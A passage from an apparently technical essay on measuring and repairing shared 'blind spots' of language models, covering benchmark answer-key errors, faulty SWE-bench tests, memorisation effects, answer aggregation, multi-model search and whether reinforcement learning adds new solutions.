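Such errors are concentrated among the tasks that no model solves. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and that a set of weak models all fail those 20 and the same 200 of the 980 questions with correct keys. Then 9% of the 220 questions that no model solves are faulty. A set of strong models might all fail only five of the questions with correct keys. The total would fall to 25, and the same 20 faulty questions would make up 80% of it.

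In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) gave 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks to 108 text-generating models, and all 108 failed the same 27. After reading each of these, they judged that 22 had the wrong answer marked as correct and the other five had no clear best answer, so none was a clear case of a shared blind spot. One of the 27 asked for a sorting program in the language Lean 4, and the answer marked as correct was a one-sentence description without any code, rather than an actual attempt at the program. All 27 came from tests in which a model picks the best of several written responses, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or software.

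### Seventeen questions that 67 models failed

Chen's paper of 26 June 2026 reported that all 67 models had failed 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions, a β of 5.2%. It reported similar joint failures in harder mathematics, programming and science. By September, an audit had overturned all of these:

| Benchmark | Failed by every model, June 2026 (superseded) | After the audit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
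| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |

According to the *CO · FAILURE* web page, headed *When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win*, 16 of the 17 MATH-500 questions had grading defects, such as the reference answers "x=5" and "864 inches²", which no response could match. A model that gave the right number presumably got no credit. On the remaining question, the fault was a truncated answer. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a similar problem on another benchmark, where the grader rejected "5 dollars" because the key was "$5".

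Chen had already replaced an answer-extraction program that got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points, and he had rerun truncated answers with more tokens. He kept a programming problem only if his grader accepted a known correct solution. But that check can't catch problems with several correct outputs. If a problem asks for any shortest route and three exist, the known solution passes and a program that prints another shortest route fails. Once the grader had special checkers for such problems, every programming problem was solved by at least one model.

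The free-response science questions had a different fault. Most of the ten that every model failed could not be answered without their original multiple-choice options. For example, a question that asks which of the following molecules has a certain symmetry makes little sense without the list of molecules.

The June result had looked well supported. Its 95% interval ran from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a β of only about 2.1%, and the discrepancy grew with the number of models, as expected if there is a common shock. The joint failures also appeared in several unrelated subjects when models had to write their own answers, but not on multiple-choice science questions.

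Grading errors explain all of this equally well. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for mistakes in grading them. A wrong answer key is a common shock because it marks every correct answer wrong. On a multiple-choice question, a model that guesses matches a wrong key as often as a right one, so with dozens of models, at least one guess usually matches the key and the question stays off the list of those every model got wrong.

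The faults also went well beyond the 17 questions. No model scored above 83.6% on the 330 questions in June, but the best one scored 98.8% in September, so at least 50 of that model's grades must have changed from wrong to right. On at least 33 of those 50 questions, some other model had received credit in June, so reviewing only the questions marked wrong for every model would have missed them.

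The corrected figures are on the web page but not in the June paper, so the paper's β of 5.2% is out of date.

### Tests that reject working patches

A software test can do the same damage as a wrong key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the cases, or 82 tasks:

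| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One of the 49 involves pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. According to the bug report, it should read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the bug report. A patch that makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but gives the function a different name fails with an import error before any test runs.

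The other common fault is that the tests cover more than the task description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a change that fixed three separate bugs, but the description given to the model covers only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

GPT-5.4 nano produced no passing patch in eight attempts on 105 of the same 500 tasks. Neither experiment's published results show how many of the 82 faulty tasks are among those 105. The number of possible blind spots could therefore be anywhere from 23 tasks (4.6% of the benchmark), if all 82 are among them, to 105 (21%), if none are.

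Both extremes are unlikely. Tasks with faulty tests are hard to pass, so many of them should be among the 105. But models do pass some of them. If no model could pass any of the 82, no pool could cover more than 418 tasks, yet the pools with one patch from each of three models covered 422.

The audit also had no comparison group. The engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't show how much more common faults are in those tasks than in the other 362. o3 consistently passed the other 362, so their tests accept some patches, but they might accept wrong ones too.

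OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review that relied on AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken, while a review by human engineers marked 249.

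The best model nevertheless passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, the engineers said the main fault was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through. At least 36 of the passes therefore came on tasks with a different main fault, such as tests that are too strict or a description that leaves out a requirement.

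### Errors that hide blind spots

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests fail without a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model could have learned from the public release notes.

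OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to see what they remembered. For at least some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. A remembered fix takes the task off the all-wrong list, but it is poor evidence that the model could repair a new bug of the same kind.

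A model's agreement with wrong answer keys can reveal exposure to a benchmark. Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its developers may have trained it on data that overlap with the benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them, but the training data are not public.

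Weak tests hide blind spots even without memorisation. *UTBoost* (2025) wrote additional tests for SWE-bench and applied them to patches that had passed the original ones. On SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 patches (15.7%) failed the new tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks, 170 of 599 (28.4%) did.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) looks for such gaps by writing plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accept, and writing new tests that catch them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). But stricter tests can also create false blind spots. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that on 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the added tests at first depended on how the reference patch behaved. The team found these tests by inspecting every task, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

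These percentages don't measure how many blind spots the original tests hid. A task joins the all-wrong list only if every patch that passed those tests was wrong. If four of a model's patches passed and one of them was correct, the task still counts as solved after the three wrong ones are rejected.

The risk of a false pass grows with the number of samples, as it did with the imperfect critics described earlier. A long sampling run can therefore remove a task from the count of blind spots even though the model never solved it. Lucky guesses have the same effect on multiple-choice questions and questions with small whole-number answers.

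### Failures that survive cleaning

Because the errors go in both directions, the obvious remedy is to clean the benchmark and test the models again. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* for samples from fifteen older benchmarks that many people considered solved. They inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong, corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from errors in the questions or keys.

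Correcting the answer key did not remove every failure, and a few of those that remained were on surprisingly simple questions. One question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models tested chose the pen. Several models also shared a mistake when asked to name the later of two events, giving the earlier one more than 85% of the time.

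Hard benchmarks are more difficult to clean because fewer people can check them. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. Reviewers confirmed 641 questions as they stood and revised 1,170. They left the other 689 as uncertain because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, outside references or more specialised expertise.

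Seven models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If they had scored close to zero on those questions before the correction, they still failed more than half of them afterward. A question can be both faulty and too hard, so deleting every faulty question could also remove real blind spots. It is better to repair the questions and test the models again.

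Using models to check the answer key carries a similar danger. If all the models share a mistake, they will agree on a wrong answer, and a careless reviewer might change a correct key to match. Zhai and colleagues had models supply answers and propose repairs, but human experts made the final decisions.

### What response patterns can and can't reveal

Since experts are expensive, several groups have tried to find faulty questions from the models' grades alone. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that models with high total scores should do better on each question. It therefore flags a question if the models that pass it tend to have low total scores. Across nine benchmarks, experts found evident flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Such flaws can change rankings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1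 rose from third-lowest to second place after revision.

Land and Bikel use a more detailed version of the item-response formula with which Zinner adjusted for difficulty. It adds a floor and a ceiling to the chance that a model with ability θ matches the key:

floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

As before, d is the question's difficulty and s its slope. For a sound question, the ceiling should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will nearly always be right. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag the question if 0 fits better. This happens when stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones.

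GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 questions with the highest scores on this measure had wrong keys. It had read other models' arguments first, so its judgements are not independent of what strong models believe. One error that the method found is in a calculus problem that asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels along its curved path. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the keyed answer became 198.7 when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro, and a later benchmark copied the mistake.

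These methods do not help with the all-wrong list. When every model fails a question, the grades don't vary, so they have no correlation with anything. Land and Bikel had to remove such questions before fitting their formula, so they read the 27 by hand.

Even when the grades vary, they can't distinguish a wrong key from a mistake that strong models share. Suppose weak models guess at a question with four options and match the key a quarter of the time, while strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option. The strong models then score worse than the weak ones, just as they would if the key were wrong. This seems to have happened with GPQA-Diamond, where the method flagged six of 165 questions even though two experts had independently confirmed each answer. Response patterns can rank questions for review, but somebody still has to solve the questions to check the key.

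### Measuring blind-spot mass step by step

The following procedure measures the share of a benchmark that lies in blind spots, and it guards against errors in both directions:

1. Choose the proposers, the number of samples k and the threshold ε before sampling, and write down the prompt, tools, temperature and token limit. For k = 8, the rule given earlier sets ε at 0.00625. The tasks should be a random sample of the work that the result is meant to describe.

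2. Run every proposer k times on every task. Save each output together with the reason the run ended, and repeat the runs that crashed or reached the token limit because of a technical fault. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) sorted 5,823 failed runs this way and found that 95% were wrong answers, 3% refusals, 2% truncations and 0.1% faults in the testing software. Chen's 17 questions show that the proportions can be very different elsewhere.

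3. List the tasks on which every run failed.

4. Mix these tasks with an equal number of randomly chosen tasks that some run solved, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. The solved tasks are the control set. Reviewers who know that every model failed a task may be too ready to blame the test, and the control set shows how often they find faults in ordinary tasks. They should judge the task, the key and the tests before they see any model's answer, as OpenAI's engineers did for SWE-Bench Pro. Only then should they examine the answers, including accepted ones, to find false passes.

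5. Repair the faulty tasks where possible and drop the rest. Then regrade all the saved answers, and rerun the models wherever the wording of a task has changed. Regrading only some of the models would be unfair, as *The Shared Word* (2026) notes about a set of Dutch word puzzles. Its team had first checked the wrong answers of a few models in detail. They then reviewed another 532 wrong answers that came up often across all the experiments, accepted three of them as correct, and rescored everything.

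6. Run each proposer again on the tasks that remain unsolved, up to 478 times for ε = 0.00625, and stop at the first correct answer. These must be new runs. The tasks are on the list because their first runs failed, so counting those failures again would exaggerate the evidence.

7. Have a person or a later model solve the tasks that are left, without access to the key. A correct solution that passes the tests proves that the task is possible and that the tests accept at least one right answer. If a later model does this, check that it didn't memorise the solution. Tasks that nobody solves stay uncertain.

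8. Report the threshold, the settings, the number of confirmed and uncertain blind spots, and a confidence interval.

Suppose that one model attempts 500 tasks eight times each and the results are as follows:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No success in eight runs | 60 |
| Faulty, and impossible to repair | 32 |
| Solved by the same model in up to 478 new runs | 11 |
| Solved only by a person or a later model | 12 |
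| Solved by nobody | 5 |

The reviewers also find that three of the 60 control tasks are faulty. At that rate, about 22 of the 440 solved tasks are faulty too, which leaves roughly 446 sound tasks in the benchmark. Twelve of these are confirmed blind spots at ε = 0.00625, and five more may be. The blind-spot mass is then between 2.7% and 3.8%, instead of the 12% estimated from the first eight runs.

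The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.4% if only the twelve confirmed tasks count, and the upper end is 6.0% if all 17 do. These bounds account for the limited number of tasks, but not for reviewers' mistakes or blind spots still hidden by false passes. If several accepted answers in the control set are wrong, the reviewers need to check more of the solved tasks before the upper figure is reliable.

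## Ways to reach answers that selection cannot

Each remedy for a blind spot makes a premise of the argument against selection false. Sunkaraneni and colleagues recommend changing the mechanism that proposes candidates, but a system can also return an answer that is not among the candidates.

### Combining wrong answers into a right one

Suppose one patch for the calendar library handles short months correctly but forgets to move to the next year after December. Another handles the change of year but still crashes on 31 January. Both fail the tests, so a selector has no correct patch to return. But a model that reads both could combine the short-month code from the first with the year-change code from the second. Researchers call this aggregation or synthesis.

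*Learning to Refine* (2025) describes a model trained to read four solutions to a mathematics problem and write its own. When all four were wrong, the model answered correctly 5.9% of the time, with rates ranging from 3.4% on MATH-500 to 9.0% on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), an answer synthesized from the samples was correct when every sample was wrong on about 1% of questions. The two results are closer than they look because the 1% is a share of all questions, while the 5.9% is a share of only the cases where all four solutions were wrong. If such cases made up a fifth of a benchmark, answering 5.9% of them correctly would raise the overall score by 1.2 percentage points.

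Even those successes may not come from combining anything. An aggregating model gets one more attempt at the problem and may simply solve it from scratch. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, checked for this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on 60 competition problems. The model answered each problem both with four candidate solutions in front of it and without them:

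| Correct candidates among the four | Model reads the candidates | Model starts afresh | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four candidates were wrong, the model did better without them. It seems to have done less of its own work when it could read them, writing about 1,700 tokens on average instead of 8,300. More than four-fifths of its wrong answers repeated a candidate's. However, solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, by 16 points, so a long and distracting prompt may be part of the explanation.

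The 27.7% also shows that many of these problems were not blind spots. Farmanfarmaian built the all-wrong sets deliberately from a larger pool of samples, so many of the failures were sampling misses, which a fifth attempt can fix. On a blind spot, a fresh attempt would almost always fail, so reading the candidates could hardly lower the model's accuracy.

A constructed test shows that the same model can combine partial results. The answer to each problem was the sum of two numbers, and each number appeared in a different wrong candidate. The model was right 76.7% of the time when it read the candidates and never when it didn't. It is unknown how often ordinary wrong answers contain partial results that can be combined this way.

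Useful pieces may be more common in long research tasks, where each run finds some of the evidence. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave an aggregating model tools to search the complete logs of eight runs. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, the open model GLM-4.7-Flash scored 27% with one run and had a coverage of 59% with eight. A majority vote scored 33%, while the same model used as the aggregator scored 56%.

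Aggregation helped most when the output was a long text and no single run contained all the good parts. On a set of difficult medical questions, one run scored 8.7, the run with the highest stated confidence scored 9.9, and the combined answer scored 28.0. Reading the logs added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

Lee and colleagues gave the logs of GLM-4.7-Flash's eight runs to a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, which then scored higher on one benchmark than the runs' coverage, the most any selector could have reached. But MiniMax-M2.5 may have supplied some of the answers from its own knowledge, since it scores 64% with a single run, compared with 49% for GLM-4.7-Flash. The evidence that correct answers can be assembled entirely from wrong runs consists of individual cases.

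Beating the best member of a group is a much weaker result than beating coverage. *PoTRE* (2026) combines several agents with different instructions on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best agent solved 35 puzzles and the synthesis solved 46. Other agents may have solved the additional eleven, in which case a perfect selector would have gotten them right too.

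### Letting criticism change the next attempt

A critic's objection can be useful even when every candidate is wrong. If the critic points out that a patch crashes on 31 March, the proposer can read this before trying again. Because the prompt now includes the objection, the next patch may have a higher success probability q.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses such a loop for programming contests. In each of several parallel threads, a model writes a program and then judges it several times. The thread stops if every verdict is favourable; otherwise, the model uses the verdicts to revise the program. Mistaken criticism can lead the model to make a correct program worse, so the system prefers the earlier version when two have equal scores.

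The loop does nothing if the critic fails to notice that the candidates are wrong. *GRACE*, the data-analysis system described earlier, tries again only when its critic rejects the whole pool. The critic rejected only 6 of the 59 pools (10.2%) in which every candidate was wrong. It also rejected 11 pools that contained a correct candidate, so most of the retries went to questions where better selection would have been enough.

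Even a critic that notices the mistake may not help. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested models on problems where a familiar formula stops working. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide grows roughly in proportion to small increases in concentration, but not to large ones. Applying the linear approximation to a doubling of concentration gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

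One study tested models on problems written for 72 physical relationships, called mechanisms. Each problem had one version where the standard formula works and a nearly identical one where it fails. Warning the models that the standard formula did not apply, without giving the right one, raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.4 percentage points.

DeepSeek V4 Flash often contradicted its own criticism. Among its wrong answers, 53% matched the standard formula's result when it had judged that formula invalid, compared with 52% when it had judged the formula valid. Such criticism can identify a formula to avoid, but the model still has to find the right one.

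Running a program gives more specific feedback. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search using such feedback consistently outperformed repeated sampling on difficult coding and engineering tasks. The method, AB-MCTS, keeps a tree of attempts and repeatedly chooses between starting a new solution and refining an old one. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over how good the result might be. It draws one value from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw, so it still occasionally tries uncertain options.

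### Passing a failed attempt to another model

The Tokyo company Sakana AI extended this search to several models, so that one can refine another's attempt. Its paper *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports results on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with up to 250 model calls per task. The models wrote their proposed rules as Python programs, and the search scored each program by how many of the task's worked examples it reproduced.

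| Method | Tasks with at least one correct program |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling from o4-mini | 23% |
| Tree search with o4-mini | 27.5% |
| Tree search with o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 | over 30% |

The search with o4-mini solved about five more tasks than repeated sampling, and adding the other two models raised the total by at least three more. On at least one task that no model had solved alone, o4-mini wrote a wrong program, and the other two models used it as a hint to write the correct one in the next step.

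That case shows how a failed attempt can help another model, but the totals don't show how often this happens. A fair control would sample independently from the same three models, with the same 250 calls. Sakana AI's published control used only o4-mini, so the extra solved tasks may be due only to the three models having different blind spots.

The larger search also left the problem of choosing which programs to submit. The benchmark normally allows two submissions per task, and a simple rule for choosing them lowered the score to 19.2%, or 23 tasks. For at least 13 tasks, therefore, the search had found a correct program that the system would not have submitted.

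Better models have since brought much larger gains on the same benchmark. In *PoTRE*, the best single agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 tasks without help from other models. Sakana AI has continued to work on mixed teams, and its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to decide which other models to call, what instructions to give them and how to combine their work.

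A search can also change the model permanently. ARC Prize, the organisation behind these puzzles, gave a paper award to SOAR, which has a language model propose and improve programs by evolutionary search. SOAR then trains the model on the record of that search, so that it proposes better programs in later searches. SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2.

### Choosing models for what they add

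A designer can change the set of models without a new search method. Even a weak model can be worth adding, as the earlier example with models A, B and C showed. To find such models from a table of graded answers, the designer starts with the model that solves the most tasks, then repeatedly adds the one that solves the most of the remaining tasks. By a standard theorem, the resulting set covers at least 63% as many tasks in the table as the best possible set of the same size.

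If another model reads the team's answers and writes the final one, coverage is no longer the right measure. Yichi Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, prove that the usual ways of choosing a team can all miss the best one. An example with yes-or-no questions shows how. Suppose the model that writes the final answer, the summariser, is right 80% of the time on its own and can consult two of four proposers:

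| Team | Accuracy of each proposer | How often the two disagree | Accuracy of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers 3 and 4 | 80% | 32% | 89.6% |
| Proposers 1 and 2 | 50% | 20% | 100% |

Proposers 3 and 4 make independent errors, so the summariser does best by taking the majority of their answers and its own. Proposers 1 and 2 are each right only half the time, but in this example they disagree exactly when the summariser's own answer is wrong, so it can reverse its answer in those cases and always be right. Choosing a team by accuracy or by disagreement would favour Proposers 3 and 4, the worse team.

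The example is artificial, but the same team found a milder version of the effect on AIME problems, where the proposer that helped a summariser most was sometimes weak by itself. Adding a weak proposer can also make a summariser less accurate, which cannot happen to a perfect selector.

The direct solution is to test whole teams, but the number of calls grows quickly. With 20 proposers there are 15,504 possible teams of five, and testing each on 300 questions would take about 4.7 million summariser calls. Adding one proposer at a time takes 27,000 calls but may miss proposers that are useful only as a pair, like proposers 1 and 2. Neither method helps with a task that every available model fails, unless the summariser can put together an answer that none of them gave.

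### Supplying the missing information

New information can help a model solve problems in its blind spots. On 17 of the physical mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 23% of the time when the standard formula failed. With a handbook of 60 formulas that included the correct one, it was right 54% of the time, and with only the correct formula, 97% of the time. The model therefore rarely failed because of the calculation. Ran and colleagues point out that these results don't show whether it had never learned the formula or merely failed to recall it.

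The 97% overstates what a designer can expect, because someone had to know which formula to supply. The handbook is a more realistic test, since the model still had to find the relevant entry. Asking models to recall useful formulas before answering required no extra preparation but helped less, adding 11 points for one small Qwen model and about one point for another.

Tools can supply information a model lacks, even when no one knows in advance what that information is. Web search may explain why ChatGPT Agent solved FrontierMath problems that no other system in the pool did, although it differed from those systems in other ways too.

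### Does reinforcement learning add solutions or repeat them?

A more lasting remedy is to retrain the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This clearly raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

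*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts the sceptical case that Yue and colleagues made in 2025. Trained models do better with one attempt, but their base models catch up with or overtake them when both get many attempts. On this view, training mostly increases how often a model produces solutions that it already produced occasionally.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues looked at this question by question. They compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model whose developers had trained it with reinforcement learning for unusually long, with the model it started from. Both made between about a thousand and sixteen thousand attempts at each of 3,404 questions:

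| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the original model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

The model therefore lost more than three questions for each one it gained through training. It also became far more reliable. On the hard graph-colouring task described earlier, an earlier version of the trained model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the original. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, that version scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40% for the original.

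Trained models probably lose solutions because they become less varied. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Siyu Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that 16 responses from a small base model typically began in almost 16 different ways, while 16 from its trained version began in about three. They then built a hybrid in which the trained model chose the token wherever the two models preferred different ones, about 4% of the time, and the base model chose the rest.

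On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0% with one attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the hybrid 18.4%. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. A few decisions therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, and a system can take them from the trained model without losing as much variety. The hybrid runs both models for every token, so it needs more compute per attempt. Both the hybrid and the trained model probably owe some of their successes at 256 attempts to lucky guesses.

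Not all training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also trained one base model on the same data in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions, maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, one of those four and a set of science and mathematics questions, reinforcement learning led 41% to 36% with one attempt but trailed 55% to 67% with 256.

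### Learning from zero successes

The usual training methods compare attempts at the same problem, and if all of them fail there is nothing to compare. With eight attempts per problem, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − q)^8 − q^8

More than half of the groups are informative at q = 10%, fewer than one in a hundred at q = 0.1%, and none at q = 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore gets the least training signal on blind spots. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such problems need some outside structure before the model can learn anything from rewards.

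Partial credit is one such structure. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, so no model could have seen it in training. On one family of puzzles, a small Qwen model failed in all 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Training that rewarded the share of tests passed improved the model for about a hundred steps, but then it got stuck, with almost no complete solutions.

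They then took the partly trained model and again rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the test puzzles, which it had not seen in training.

Partial credit doesn't always work. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried several partial-credit methods and rewards for variety on a graph-search task that their model never solved, and all of them failed. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked without changing the algorithm. A plausible explanation is that partial credit helps only when partly correct answers lead towards complete ones, while easier tasks let the model find complete solutions from the start.

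The physics experiments provide the most detailed evidence so far. Ran and colleagues counted how often two small models solved each mechanism before training. For 19 combinations of model and mechanism, there was no success in 1,280 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model only three of them. They then trained one model for another 200 steps on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, and it still learned none. On seven of the eight, roughly 8,500 attempts per mechanism earned no reward.

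A few worked examples helped one model learn mechanisms that it rarely or never solved. Ran and colleagues took 17 such mechanisms that the model had not learned through earlier reinforcement learning. They randomly assigned zero, one, two or four example programs to each mechanism, trained the model on these programs and then repeated the reinforcement learning. With two runs per mechanism, the model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 runs with examples and in none of the eight without.

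The examples seem to have worked mainly by giving reinforcement learning something to reinforce. The model was only 3.3% accurate after training on a single example, but reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 55.0%. The same model had produced the example programs when given the correct formula, so nobody had to write them.

The model could even act as its own teacher. For seven mechanisms, it solved the difficult version only when the prompt contained the formula. Ran and colleagues trained it to match, token by token, the predictions of a copy that could see the formula. Its accuracy without the formula rose from zero to 71%. Accuracy stayed at zero when the teacher saw no formula or the wrong one.

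| Tasks | Successes before training | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-sorting puzzles | None in 128 attempts per puzzle | Partial credit, then reward for complete solutions | Nearly 100% solved |
| Graph search | None | Easier tasks added | Eventually solved |
| 19 physics cases | None in 1,280 attempts each | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 learned |
| 26 physics cases | Few or none | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 16 learned |
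| 7 physics mechanisms | None | Copying a teacher that sees the formula | 71% accuracy |

### How much of the dispute is about measurement?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new solution. If the test set for the robot puzzles contained 100 puzzles with 128 attempts each, the base model failed 12,800 times. A model with q = 0.00001 on every puzzle would have an 88% chance of also failing every time. But at that rate, 450 training steps of 768 attempts each would produce three or four successes on average. The same training run could therefore count as discovering a solution or as amplifying a very rare one, and no practical test of the base model could show which it was.

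Chance also affects the count of questions gained and lost. If training leaves q unchanged at 1/n, and each model makes n attempts at a question, there is a 47% chance that exactly one model will solve it. Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses in the ProRL comparison must be due to chance. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why there were so many more losses.

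A lucky success can also make a problem look solvable when it isn't. Ran and colleagues reran the rare correct physics programs with new numbers, and only about half still gave the right answer. When they counted only the programs that still worked, success before training predicted even more clearly which mechanisms the model would learn.

But measurement cannot explain the difference between training methods. On the robot puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions failed when training started from the original model, but succeeded after a stage of training with partial credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning left most of the never-solved physics cases unlearned, while training on randomly assigned examples fixed many similar cases. The sceptics seem to be right about ordinary reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, and their opponents seem to be right that other training can go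 further. For a system that draws eight samples, raising q from 0.00001 to 0.9 removes a blind spot whether or not the solution is new.

The repaired skills may be narrow. The physics examples and the test problems came from the same templates, with different numbers. On 46 textbook problems of the same general kind, the model trained with examples scored 19.0% and the one trained without them scored 15.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Leading models allowed to reason at length scored 97% to 99% on those problems, so the strongest models did not share the blind spots that Ran and colleagues repaired in small ones.

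Ordinary reinforcement learning also made some of the remaining errors more uniform. On mechanisms not seen in training, the share of wrong answers that matched the standard formula rose from 31% to about 51%. A majority vote becomes less reliable when wrong answers agree more often, so training that raises pass@1 can make the remaining failures harder for a selector to detect.
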